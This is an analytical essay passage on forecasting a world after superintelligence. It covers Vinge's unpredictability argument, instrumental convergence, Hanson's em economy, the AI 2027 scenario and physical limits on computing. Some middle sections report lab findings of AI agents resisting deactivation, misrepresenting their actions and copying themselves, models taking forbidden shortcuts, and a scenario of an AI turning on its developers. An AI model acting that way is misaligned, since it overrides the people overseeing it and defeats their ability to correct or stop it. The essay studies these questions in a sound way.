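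Sullivan had a more formal version of the same objection, based on computation: "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." A slow general-purpose computer can run any program that a fast one can, given enough time and memory, and a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computation one step at a time. People who expect superhuman AI generally believe that thinking is a kind of computation, so they can't easily claim that an AI's thoughts would be beyond humans in principle.

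In practice, the emulation would be far too slow. At one step per second, a person would need about 32 million years to work through one second of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second. Sullivan accepted that a detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it came, and compared the problem to an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day. A person could also execute every step of a program by hand without understanding what it is for. So Sullivan's argument rebuts the claim that some thoughts are forever closed to people, but a forecaster needs to understand those thoughts before they take effect.

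Hanson's (1998) argument in *Incomprehensible Minds* is more useful because it doesn't depend on emulating anything. He points out that psychology, computer science and related fields already have many concepts for describing the minds of people, animals and computers. People can use these concepts to survey "a zoo of possible minds" and ask which ones somebody would want to build and which would do well in competition. There would be too many combinations to work out in detail, so the picture would become vague, as pictures of the future usually do. But the future would be incomprehensible only if none of these concepts described the minds that matter most, and if those minds appeared before the world had got very far with building the kinds people can already imagine.

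This could happen. The AI systems of the 2020s are a mixed case, since their developers can't explain most of what goes on inside them but can describe how they were trained and often predict what they will do. Hanson shows that the claim that existing concepts are insufficient is a substantial one about psychology, which an analogy with goldfish can't support by itself, though he doesn't show that those concepts are sufficient.

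### What insects know about people

Hal Finney drew a different conclusion from the animal analogy. He argued that insects probably don't understand anything, so it is misleading to say that they fail to understand people. It is fairer to ask whether an insect's built-in model of the world works as well for people as it does for everything else, and often it does. A butterfly avoids large animals, which protects it from people who want to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived very successfully among people without knowing anything about human society. By analogy, people might predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without being able to follow a posthuman's thoughts.

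This is the best objection to the ability argument because it works even if the gap is as large as Vinge feared. In his 1998 reply, Vinge himself considered the possibility that people might coexist with superhumans without recognising them as intelligent, and might see them as just another force of nature. Finney's insects are in roughly that position, and people do learn to predict many things about forces of nature.

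Insects can predict some of what large animals do, but natural selection gave them this ability. Over millions of years, those that predicted badly died, and today's butterflies descend from those that happened to flee. The first people to live with superhuman minds would have no such history behind them. Insects' predictions also cover what large animals have usually done, not what people might invent. Nothing in cockroaches' evolution prepared them for insecticide, which was what they most needed to know about people. People might likewise predict some of what superhuman minds would do, but their predictions may well leave out what matters.

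### Predicting a better chess player

The logical argument does not depend on analogies, and its standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Deep Blue's programmers played much worse than the program, so by building it they gave up the ability to foresee all its moves.

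Yudkowsky used this argument in several essays. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned it into a general claim about AI in a 2019 paper, "Unpredictability of AI". His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict all the decisions of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can accurately predict all its decisions. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't precisely and consistently predict the specific actions such a system will take, even if they know its final goals.

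The argument is sound, but only within narrow limits. It rules out predicting every move, but a beginner can still predict some, such as a recapture that any sensible player would make. It applies to decisions and not physical performance, since knowing where a sprinter's feet will land doesn't enable anyone to run that fast. Arbital's qualification "without machine aid" is also important, because someone with a second copy of a program can often find its next move by running the copy, without becoming any better at chess. And in a very simple game, such as noughts and crosses, people already know how to play perfectly, so no machine can surprise them with a better move.

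The argument also applies to any difference in ability, not just to superhuman intelligence. A club player can't predict every move of a slightly better club player, for the same reason. Because this limit has always existed between people of unequal ability, it can't mark a break in history. If "unpredictable" meant only what Yampolskiy's theorem shows, the aftermath of the singularity would be unpredictable in the same way that a grandmaster's games already are.

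### When the result is easier to predict than the moves

Chess also shows how much the logical argument leaves open. The gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. If the stronger player is ahead by D points, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
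| 100 | 64% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

A chess spectator who can guess nine out of ten of the stronger player's moves, which would be remarkably good, still has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of guessing them all in a forty-move game. Another spectator, who doesn't know the rules, can look up the ratings, see a lead of 400 points and expect the favourite to score about 91 points in a hundred games. In a ten-game match with no draws, the favourite wins the match about 999 times in 1,000.

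As an agent becomes more capable, people become less confident about its exact actions but more confident about the final outcome. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty. Naming it after Vinge is a little ironic, because confidence about the outcome contradicts the idea that people can know nothing about minds more capable than their own.

Someone can know how a game will end without knowing which moves will lead there. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a human opponent writes down how likely each legal move seems. An opponent with no idea what Deep Blue will do could give each of twenty legal moves a 5 per cent chance. RandomBlue then chooses its move at random, using those probabilities.

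The human assigns the same probabilities to either machine's next move, but has very different expectations about who will win. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the human should worry, because Deep Blue has probably found an advantage that the human missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably just a mistake. The human knows that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it, but the probabilities for single moves don't include that knowledge. Real people need it because they can't work out the consequences of every move, as a person with unlimited computing power could.

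Predicting the outcome depends on knowing the agent's goal. In losing chess, the aim is to lose all of one's own pieces. A spectator who knew that one player was much stronger, but not whether the game was ordinary chess or losing chess, couldn't say whether that player would end up with most of the pieces or none. Greater ability makes the outcome more certain only for someone who knows the goal, because anyone else can tell only that the agent will get something it wants.

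Arbital suggests that knowing an agent's goal is not always necessary. People who found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. People can also infer an agent's goal from what it has achieved before. These are good points about a machine that already exists, but they are less helpful before the first superintelligence, when there is nothing to examine.

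Knowing a superintelligence's goal may also not be enough to predict the aftermath. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport. He can predict that they will arrive without knowing which streets the friend will take. The route usually doesn't matter to a passenger, but it might matter much more to someone who lives on one of those streets. People living alongside a superintelligence could be in that resident's position. They might know exactly what its goal was and have no idea what it would do to their surroundings to achieve it.

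An agent is also harder to predict when it has more ways to act. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Chess programs are predictable in the wider world because they can act only within the game. A superintelligence that could act in the wider world would not have this limit.

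The favourite's 91 per cent also depends on its lead over a particular opponent. Two equally strong players each have an expected score of 50 per cent, however strong they are. If the aftermath contained several superhuman agents of similar ability with conflicting goals, an observer could not use Vingean uncertainty to predict which of them would win.

### Vinge's retreat

In the discussion that Hanson organised in 1998, Bostrom raised an objection that applies whatever the reason for the unpredictability. Taken strictly, the claim of unpredictability means that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity. But then nobody could anticipate how different actions would affect that world, so there would be no reason to try to make the singularity happen in a desirable way.

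The strict claim could still be true, because the future might really be beyond anyone's control. But believing it means giving up a lot, and Vinge had not done so. In his 1993 essay, he compared people to someone standing above an avalanche. They could still set the initial conditions and make things happen in ways that were "less inimical than others", even if the right nudge wasn't clear. That advice makes sense only if people can foresee that some nudges will have better results than others.

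Bostrom also distinguished between knowing what posthumans will do and knowing what it is like to be one. People might be as unable to imagine posthuman experience as goldfish are to imagine human life, and still be able to predict much of what posthumans do. Many of Vinge's examples, such as minds that merge, are better evidence that posthuman experience would be hard to imagine than that posthuman behaviour would be hard to predict.

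Vinge conceded in his replies that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way, and said he had come to find a similar view more plausible over the previous five or ten years. He described a superhuman whose conscious part might be no deeper than a person's. It would make decisions using vast amounts of information sorted by its unconscious parts, much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Such a being is fairly easy to imagine, but it might still be very hard to predict, because its decisions would depend on unconscious processing that nobody could follow.

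He also wrote that if takeoff was soft, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death", which implies that he didn't think all such speculation was useless. He had also made his explanation of the metaphor milder, now describing a singularity as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary", suggesting that such a description exists. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) later made a similar concession, calling the event horizon difficult rather than impossible to see past.

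Vinge's intuition changed less than his argument. In a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people. He also returned to his goldfish example, saying that a goldfish could not understand the interview.

Vinge reduced the milder claim he defended in 1998 to two points: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson had already said it was hard to object much to this wording, but he wanted a claim specific enough to analyse. After reading the two points, he complained that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that superhumans would bring big changes.

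Vinge was claiming more than that the changes would be big. If progress became qualitatively less understandable, the way people had coped with earlier inventions would be a poor guide to coping with later ones. But he gave no way to measure how much less understandable progress would become, or to tell which parts of the future would be affected.

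## What could be predicted all the same?

In 1998, Nick Bostrom objected to the claim of unpredictability and made a forecast. He predicted that whatever came out of the singularity would colonise space, spreading outwards as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Vinge had suggested that people see no aliens because advanced civilisations are too strange to interact with, but Bostrom's forecast implies that such civilisations would be easy to notice.

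Forecasters need a method that works without knowing what a superintelligence will think. Some reason from the goals it will have, some from the means that almost any goal requires, and some from competitive pressure. Others write out a detailed scenario and ask at each step what would plausibly happen next.

### From goals to an end state

Bostrom noted that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence what they value. These minds would have the technology to make the world match their values. A forecaster who knew which values would prevail could therefore work out where the world was heading without foreseeing the steps. Arbital's "Vingean uncertainty" applies the same reasoning to chess, where an observer can predict that a much stronger player will win without predicting the moves.

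He called this the track hypothesis. Suppose that only a fairly small number of values are likely to be common among the most influential people when the first superintelligence appears. For each value, there is a state of the world that realises it as fully as possible. Once events are on a track towards one of these states, they continue until they reach it. If the winning value were pleasure, matter throughout the colonised region would gradually be rearranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

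Bostrom admitted that even a correct forecast of this kind might tell people little, because it could be very hard to work out which arrangement it describes. A more serious problem is that the designers have to succeed in giving the superintelligence the value they intended. In 1998 he acknowledged that they might fail, but thought they would have to make a serious mistake to do so. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

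Bostrom's emphasis later changed. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He thought it was probably easier, technically, to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. If he is right, the possible end states include many that nobody wants, and the full list is far too long to be much of a forecast.

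The track hypothesis also holds only if a single agent wins. Several agents with different values might reach a compromise that gives none of them its ideal world. Some values also do not specify an end state. A superintelligence that wanted only to protect people from violence would rule out many futures without choosing among the rest.

### From the means that most goals share

Forecasters may be able to predict some of an AI's behavior without knowing its goal, if agents with very different goals would do some of the same things. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) predicted that, unless its designers took special care, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument about resisting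 shutdown to a single step: a machine that is off plays no chess, so a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on.

Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue an aim without one, as most people do when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

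The thesis strengthens the colonisation forecast, because the forecast no longer depends much on which value wins. An agent with self-copying space probes would have to build only the first one. Even if it cared about nothing beyond its home planet, it could use distant resources to build defences, or computers that plan how best to use the planet. Bostrom thought that even an agent whose goal was to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32.

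The paperclip case works only if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do. Suppose the chance of a miscount starts at one in a million and each check halves it. The tenth check then lowers the chance by only about one in a billion, so even a very small downside would stop the agent. Astronomers have seen no expanding civilisations, which is a problem for the wider forecast too. Perhaps no superintelligence has arisen close enough to see, but the lack of sightings is mild evidence against the idea that superintelligences are common and nearly always expand.

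In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put the argument about resources into a mathematical model. They divided the universe into regions and gave an agent a utility function that scores how good each region's final state is. The agent is indifferent to a region if the region's score is the same whatever happens there. It may still use that region's resources, because extra resources can never make its best plan worse and often make a better one possible.

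For example, suppose an agent cares about a factory but not about the meadow next to it. If covering the meadow with solar panels takes 10 units of energy and the panels produce 15, the factory gains 5. The agent would leave the meadow alone if the panels produced only 8, or if the people who lived there could raise the energy needed to 20. In the model, agents trade with others only while trade brings in more than they could get by force or other means. If the model is right, a superintelligence could endanger people even if it had nothing against them, but only if taking their resources used less than it gained.

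### Useful, pursued and pursued to the end

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the thesis combines claims that need separate support. Power may be useful for many goals, but it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it. Even if they do, they may not go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

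He also criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which supports the thesis by counting possible goals. In a simple example of the counting, an agent can either be switched off, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and choose between two others. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six orders. Being off is best in two of them, so staying on is better in the other four. If staying on gave the agent nine states to choose from, it would be better in nine-tenths of the orders.

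Thorstad objects by replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and the world outside has ten, the same counting favours Dreamland nine times out of ten. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike. But then we can't predict what the agent will do from the number of states. The objection works against the counting but not against Omohundro's argument, since a robot can't play chess when it is switched off.

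Thorstad is less convincing when he turns to current language models. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But giving the right answer in a conversation is much easier than acting on it through months of work, and the question made the moral problem obvious.

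His distinction matters more for judging danger than for prediction. An argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, that agents will pursue power until people have none. But the weaker claim, that most superintelligences will gather resources and avoid being switched off, would already be useful to a forecaster.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much. We often can't tell which option would give an agent more power without knowing its final goals. A laboratory and an army both provide power, but which provides more depends on what the agent wants to do. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This seems right, because having both the laboratory and the army is at least as good as having either one, whatever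 the goal.

### What present models do

AI agents have already shown some of the predicted behaviour in laboratories. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments by Anthropic and by Palisade Research and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI systems. Agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they had done and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin argues that they did this because they were pursuing goals, had tools and understood their situation, not because they had a survival instinct. The experimenters had set up adversarial situations, so the results don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

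In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to measure this with more ordinary tasks. They gave ten models seven computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. In one job, a team was short of money for cloud services, and the shortcut was to take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for none.

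The differences between versions of the tasks are more informative than the average. Shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210 when the researchers blocked the official route. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In versions that permitted the shortcut, models took it less often when it did not help with the task. So a shortcut's usefulness seems to influence whether models take it, as the thesis requires.

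Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say this does not confirm the thesis, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. Their models were all trying to complete assigned jobs, so the test could not show whether agents with very different final goals would converge on the same means.

The thesis is also hard to refute with tests like these. Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". If a model resists shutdown, the result fits the prediction, and if it doesn't, its developers may have trained the tendency out. When the official route was blocked in the cloud-services job, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. That is good news about current training, but anyone making a forecast about superintelligence would have to say how much counteracting is enough.

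### From competition: *The Age of Em*

Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* is the most detailed attempt to apply standard social science to a world after people. "Em", short for emulation, is his word for an upload made by scanning a human brain. Hanson assumed that ems arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, that nobody knows how to make more than small changes to them, and that they compete in markets with fairly little regulation. Because ems think like people, he could use what economists and psychologists already know about people.

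Hanson's forecast for wages shows how the method works. Suppose an em costs $2 an hour to run and can earn $20. Anyone who makes another copy gains $18 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down to nearly $2. He therefore expected most ems to earn little more than the cost of their hardware. Employers would copy the most productive workers, so most ems would descend from only a few hundred people. Ordinary humans could no longer compete for jobs, but those who owned shares or land in the em economy could live well.

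He also estimated that a typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human, and that the economy would double about every month. This is slower than his earlier growth modes suggested, but it would still multiply output by about 4,000 in a year. A signal needs at least a thousandth of a second to travel 300 kilometres, which would feel like a full second to a typical em. Ems who worked together would therefore need to be close to one another, so Hanson predicted a few enormous, dense cities. He thought the era might last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as a thousand years or more.

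Hanson's approach covers a limited part of the future. Ems are superhuman mainly in speed, which puts them in Vinge's "weakly" superhuman category, and Hanson did not claim to know what would follow them. The assumption that ems come first also looks doubtful in 2026, because companies have built the leading AI systems by training networks on data, not by scanning brains. If that assumption is wrong, the argument about wages could still hold, since any software worker is cheap to copy, but the forecasts that depend on human psychology could not.

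A different objection applies even if the technology develops as Hanson expected. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that economic rationality would make some behaviour predictable if there were several independent, competing agents, but he suspected there might not be. He later used the word "singleton" for a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which could decide global policy alone. The wage in the example falls because anyone who pays $20 faces competitors who pay less. A singleton would have no competitors, so it could pay $20, pay nothing or ban copying.

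In the 1998 debate that Finney and colleagues preserve, Hanson argued that progress in AI seemed to depend on many small insights that take years of reading and experience to accumulate. If so, one project would struggle to get far enough ahead of all the others to become a singleton. But if the first AI to do the research could gather those insights in a few weeks, its lead might be large enough.

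Before choosing a method, forecasters would therefore need to know whether one agent will dominate. Hanson's reasoning applies only if there are rivals, but Bostrom warned that rivals complicate the case for instrumental convergence in ways that nobody fully understands. For example, an agent that started late might have no reason to launch space probes because others had already taken all the resources in space.

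### From a scenario: "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, takes the opposite approach to the track hypothesis by describing events step by step. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They wrote about one period, asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. In the story, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in early 2027, take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of the year.

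The story splits in late 2027, when the leading American company finds evidence that its best AI is working against it. In the "race" ending, the company carries on because China is close behind. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to an AI that is easier to monitor and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee. People survive, grow rich and begin to settle the solar system.

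The scenario gives the AI a goal and uses instrumental convergence to suggest what it would do about rivals, shutdown and resources, so it does not need to describe a superintelligence's thoughts. Both endings include expansion into space, but only one has people in it. The exact means are much less certain, because a superintelligence might have a better plan than biological weapons that humans could not be expected to think of.

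Kokotajlo and his colleagues described their forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because the effects of AI on AI research start to compound in 2027. They called the whole task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but argued that it was worth trying anyway. A definite story can expose steps that don't fit together, and readers can say exactly where they disagree with it.

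Early in 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measures they could quantify had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. This is useful evidence about dates: if that ratio continued, something the scenario places three years after the start would take four and a half. But most of the early predictions extend existing trends, such as benchmark scores and spending on computers, and someone very good at those could still be hopeless at the late ones, which are about what a superintelligence wants and how governments respond.

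The two endings share every event until late 2027, so a perfect score on the predictions for 2025 and 2026 would support both equally. A reader who thought the race ending twice as likely as the slowdown ending before seeing the score should still think so afterwards.

### How much detail can a forecast carry?

The table gives grades for forecasts from all these methods, ranging from broad constraints to particular events. The grade for the constraint from physical law depends on present physics being roughly right.

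| Forecast | Kind | How it could fail | Confidence it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonies will not spread faster than light | Broad constraint | Present physics is wrong | High |
| A dominant superintelligence will gather resources and protect itself | Aggregate tendency | Its goals are modest, or its designers counteract the tendency | Moderate |
| Workers who are cheap to copy will earn little more than their running costs | Aggregate tendency | A singleton or strong regulation prevents competition | Moderate with many competitors, low otherwise |
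| The economy will double every month | Aggregate tendency with a number | Ems never arrive, or factories take longer to build | Low |
| An AI will kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 | Particular event | Any one of many steps goes differently | Very low |

A story about the future quickly becomes less likely as steps are added, because every step has to be right. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only a 12 per cent chance of being right, and few steps in a story about superintelligence are as likely as 90 per cent.

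But an outcome can be much more likely than any one story that illustrates it. Someone might reasonably give the race ending, with its biological weapons and its date, less than one chance in a thousand, but could still give a one in ten chance to superintelligent AI taking control from people, since that could happen in many other ways.

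## Would design stop improving at physical limits?

A machine that kept improving its own design would eventually run out of improvements. Physics limits how many calculations a computer can do with a joule of energy and how much weight a cable can bear, and no colony can spread faster than light. These limits rule out infinite progress, which hardly anyone predicts, though some critics treat them as a refutation of the singularity. Whether they also rule out a large, sudden jump depends on how far away they are and how quickly the machine would reach them.

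### A leap and then a plateau

Drexler, an enthusiast for nanotechnology, gave one of the clearest statements of this saturation argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He predicted "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things by placing atoms exactly where a designer wanted them. Assemblers would make computers that ran automated engineering systems a million times faster than a human brain. Technology would then take a "great upward leap" to the limits set by natural law, and progress would halt on a "lofty plateau" in the fields that reached those limits.

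Drexler also proposed a way around the factory delay that prevents the four-year runaway. Assemblers would make experimental equipment in minutes, and engineers could test designs in simulation before the first assembler existed. Once it did, they might build years' worth of designs all at once.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later turned to brain research, cited the same plateau as an argument against the singularity. He told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that computers can only get so big and so fast, so self-improvement would lead to the same place and "we'd just get there a bit faster". Hawkins and Drexler both expect progress to level off, but they disagree about how fast it will be before then, and the existence of a limit doesn't settle that question.

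Gregory Benford's 1998 "resistive term" covers both ordinary breakdowns and physical limits. He added that nobody who passed through the singularity would fly faster than light. Vinge replied that it would be interesting to see how the term would appear. He thought there might be problems nobody had guessed, but that some barriers people regarded as immutable might turn out to be misconceptions.

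Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides* describes earlier misconceptions of this kind. Learned people dismissed heavier-than-air flight, and then flights to the Moon, because they confused the limits of their technology with the limits of the possible. The same text stresses that real limits exist and that nanotechnology would only bring engineers closer to them. Drexler turned this idea into a law, recorded in Edge's *Drexler's Law*, that physical technology evolves towards the limits set by physical law.

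Some fields are much closer to their limits than others. A gas power station that already turns 60 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity can never become twice as efficient. Rockets had more room to improve in the 1980s. By Drexler's figures, putting a kilogram into orbit then cost thousands of dollars, of which only a few went on fuel. A launch that burned the same fuel could therefore become roughly a thousand times cheaper, but no cheaper than that unless fuel prices fell. Computing has far more room to improve than either power stations or rockets.

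### What a ceiling does to the equation

The logistic equation is the standard model of growth towards a ceiling:

dx/dt = g·x·(1 − x/K)

Here x is the growing quantity, g is its initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. The bracket is almost 1 while x is small and falls to 0 at the ceiling. Multiplying out gives g·x − g·x²/K, and the second part is a resistive term of the kind Benford had in mind.

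Hyperbolic growth is a better test, because it has an infinity to remove. The four-year example, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, follows the curve x = 4/(4 − t). Its equation is dx/dt = x²/4. With the same bracket added, it becomes:

dx/dt = (x²/4)·(1 − x/K)

Now x can never pass K, so it no longer reaches infinity. The original formula did so at the end of year 4. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, x is only about 209 a week before then. It passes half a million about 25 minutes after the end of year 4 and reaches 99 per cent of the ceiling about 12 minutes later.

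Physical limits would hardly slow improvement until the final hour of the week, so the resistive term that represents them would probably not make that week less alarming to people living through it. Factory delays would slow any real machine much earlier.

### The cost of erasing a bit

The best-known physical limit on computing concerns energy. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

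In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd explains why erasing information requires energy. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. The computer can simply move it to another bit, but if it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat.

Comparing this limit with a real chip requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. An arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) allows for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10. At 10 bits per operation, the limit is about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

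Forethought estimates that the best chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule. Each operation used as much energy as erasing 35 million bits requires in theory. Assuming an operation needs to erase only ten bits, efficiency could still improve about three-millionfold, or by between 21 and 22 doublings. If each operation had to erase 100 bits instead, the room for improvement would shrink by only a little over three doublings.

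Chips have improved since then, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about 1.5-fold between March 2025 and late 2026, leaving room for about a two-millionfold improvement.

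### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the output determines the input. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the computer has lost the information about which one it was.

In the 1950s von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must release kT ln 2 of heat. He was wrong, because only operations that lose information must release it, and a computer can avoid them. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that any computation can be done in reversible steps, which lose no information.

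The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the first two, which are still there, so no information is lost. A long calculation done this way leaves behind many intermediate bits. To return them to their starting values without erasing information, the computer can copy out the answer and run the calculation backwards, which roughly doubles the number of steps.

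If engineers could build large reversible computers, the limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule would no longer apply. Lloyd mentions working reversible electronic circuits that release considerably less heat than ordinary ones. But real components make errors, and correcting them means erasing the wrong bits, which releases heat. If one operation in a billion goes wrong and each error requires one erasure, the minimum heat per operation is a billionth of Landauer's figure. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate because manufacturers would have to redesign their chips substantially to use them. Reversible computing could therefore raise the limit a great deal, but nobody can yet usefully estimate how much.

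### A kilogram of computer

Even a computer that wastes no energy has other limits. In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived a maximum rate of information processing from the energy contained in matter, mc². Dividing that energy by Planck's constant gives about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for a kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

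Lloyd starts instead from a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A quantum system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a state reliably distinguishable from the first, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. For one kilogram, E is about 9 × 10^16 joules and the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. That is exactly four times Bremermann's figure, so Bremermann's answer was close even if his reasoning wasn't sound.

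Nobody is likely to build this machine. It would have to convert all its mass into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would require about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more relevant. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit and flipped it 10^15 times a second, the total would be 10^40 operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* proposes tighter bounds based on gravity. They lower the limit for the exploding kilogram by three to nine powers of ten, depending on how much of the work it does in parallel, but lower the limit for ordinary matter only to about 10^39 operations a second.

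Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, according to Ho and colleagues. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, that makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. By this rough comparison, a kilogram of ordinary matter at Lloyd's limit would perform nearly 10^21 times as many operations a second, a gap of almost 70 doublings.

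An ordinary computer could not use most of that margin, because it erases bits and the resulting heat would stop it long before quantum mechanics did. If each of the 10^40 operations erased just one bit, the kilogram would give off nearly 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a million times the power that humanity uses.

### Waiting for light

Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 16 centimetres in one cycle of the H100. Crossing a data centre a kilometre wide takes at least 3.3 millionths of a second, or about 6,000 cycles. This delay limits the speed of any chain of reasoning in which each step needs results from the other end of the machine. It doesn't limit the total number of operations, since distant parts of the machine can work on different things in the meantime. In Lloyd's extreme computer, each bit could flip ten billion times while a signal crossed from one side to the other.

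The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 thousandths of a second to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels about three million times faster. By this rough comparison, a machine the size of a brain could think up to about three million times as fast as a person, if both needed the same number of crossings for each thought. A machine that filled the kilometre-wide data centre could think at most about 450 times as fast.

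Drexler's figure of a million times human speed is within the first limit but far above the second. The four-year example assumes that the designers keep getting faster, which the speed of light would eventually prevent even if energy were unlimited. Growth from adding more designers could continue.

### Where conventional chips would stop

Engineers will reach the limits of current chip technology much sooner. Almost all processors today use CMOS, a way of making circuits from pairs of silicon transistors. To estimate how efficient CMOS chips could become, Ho and colleagues added up the energy each operation needs.

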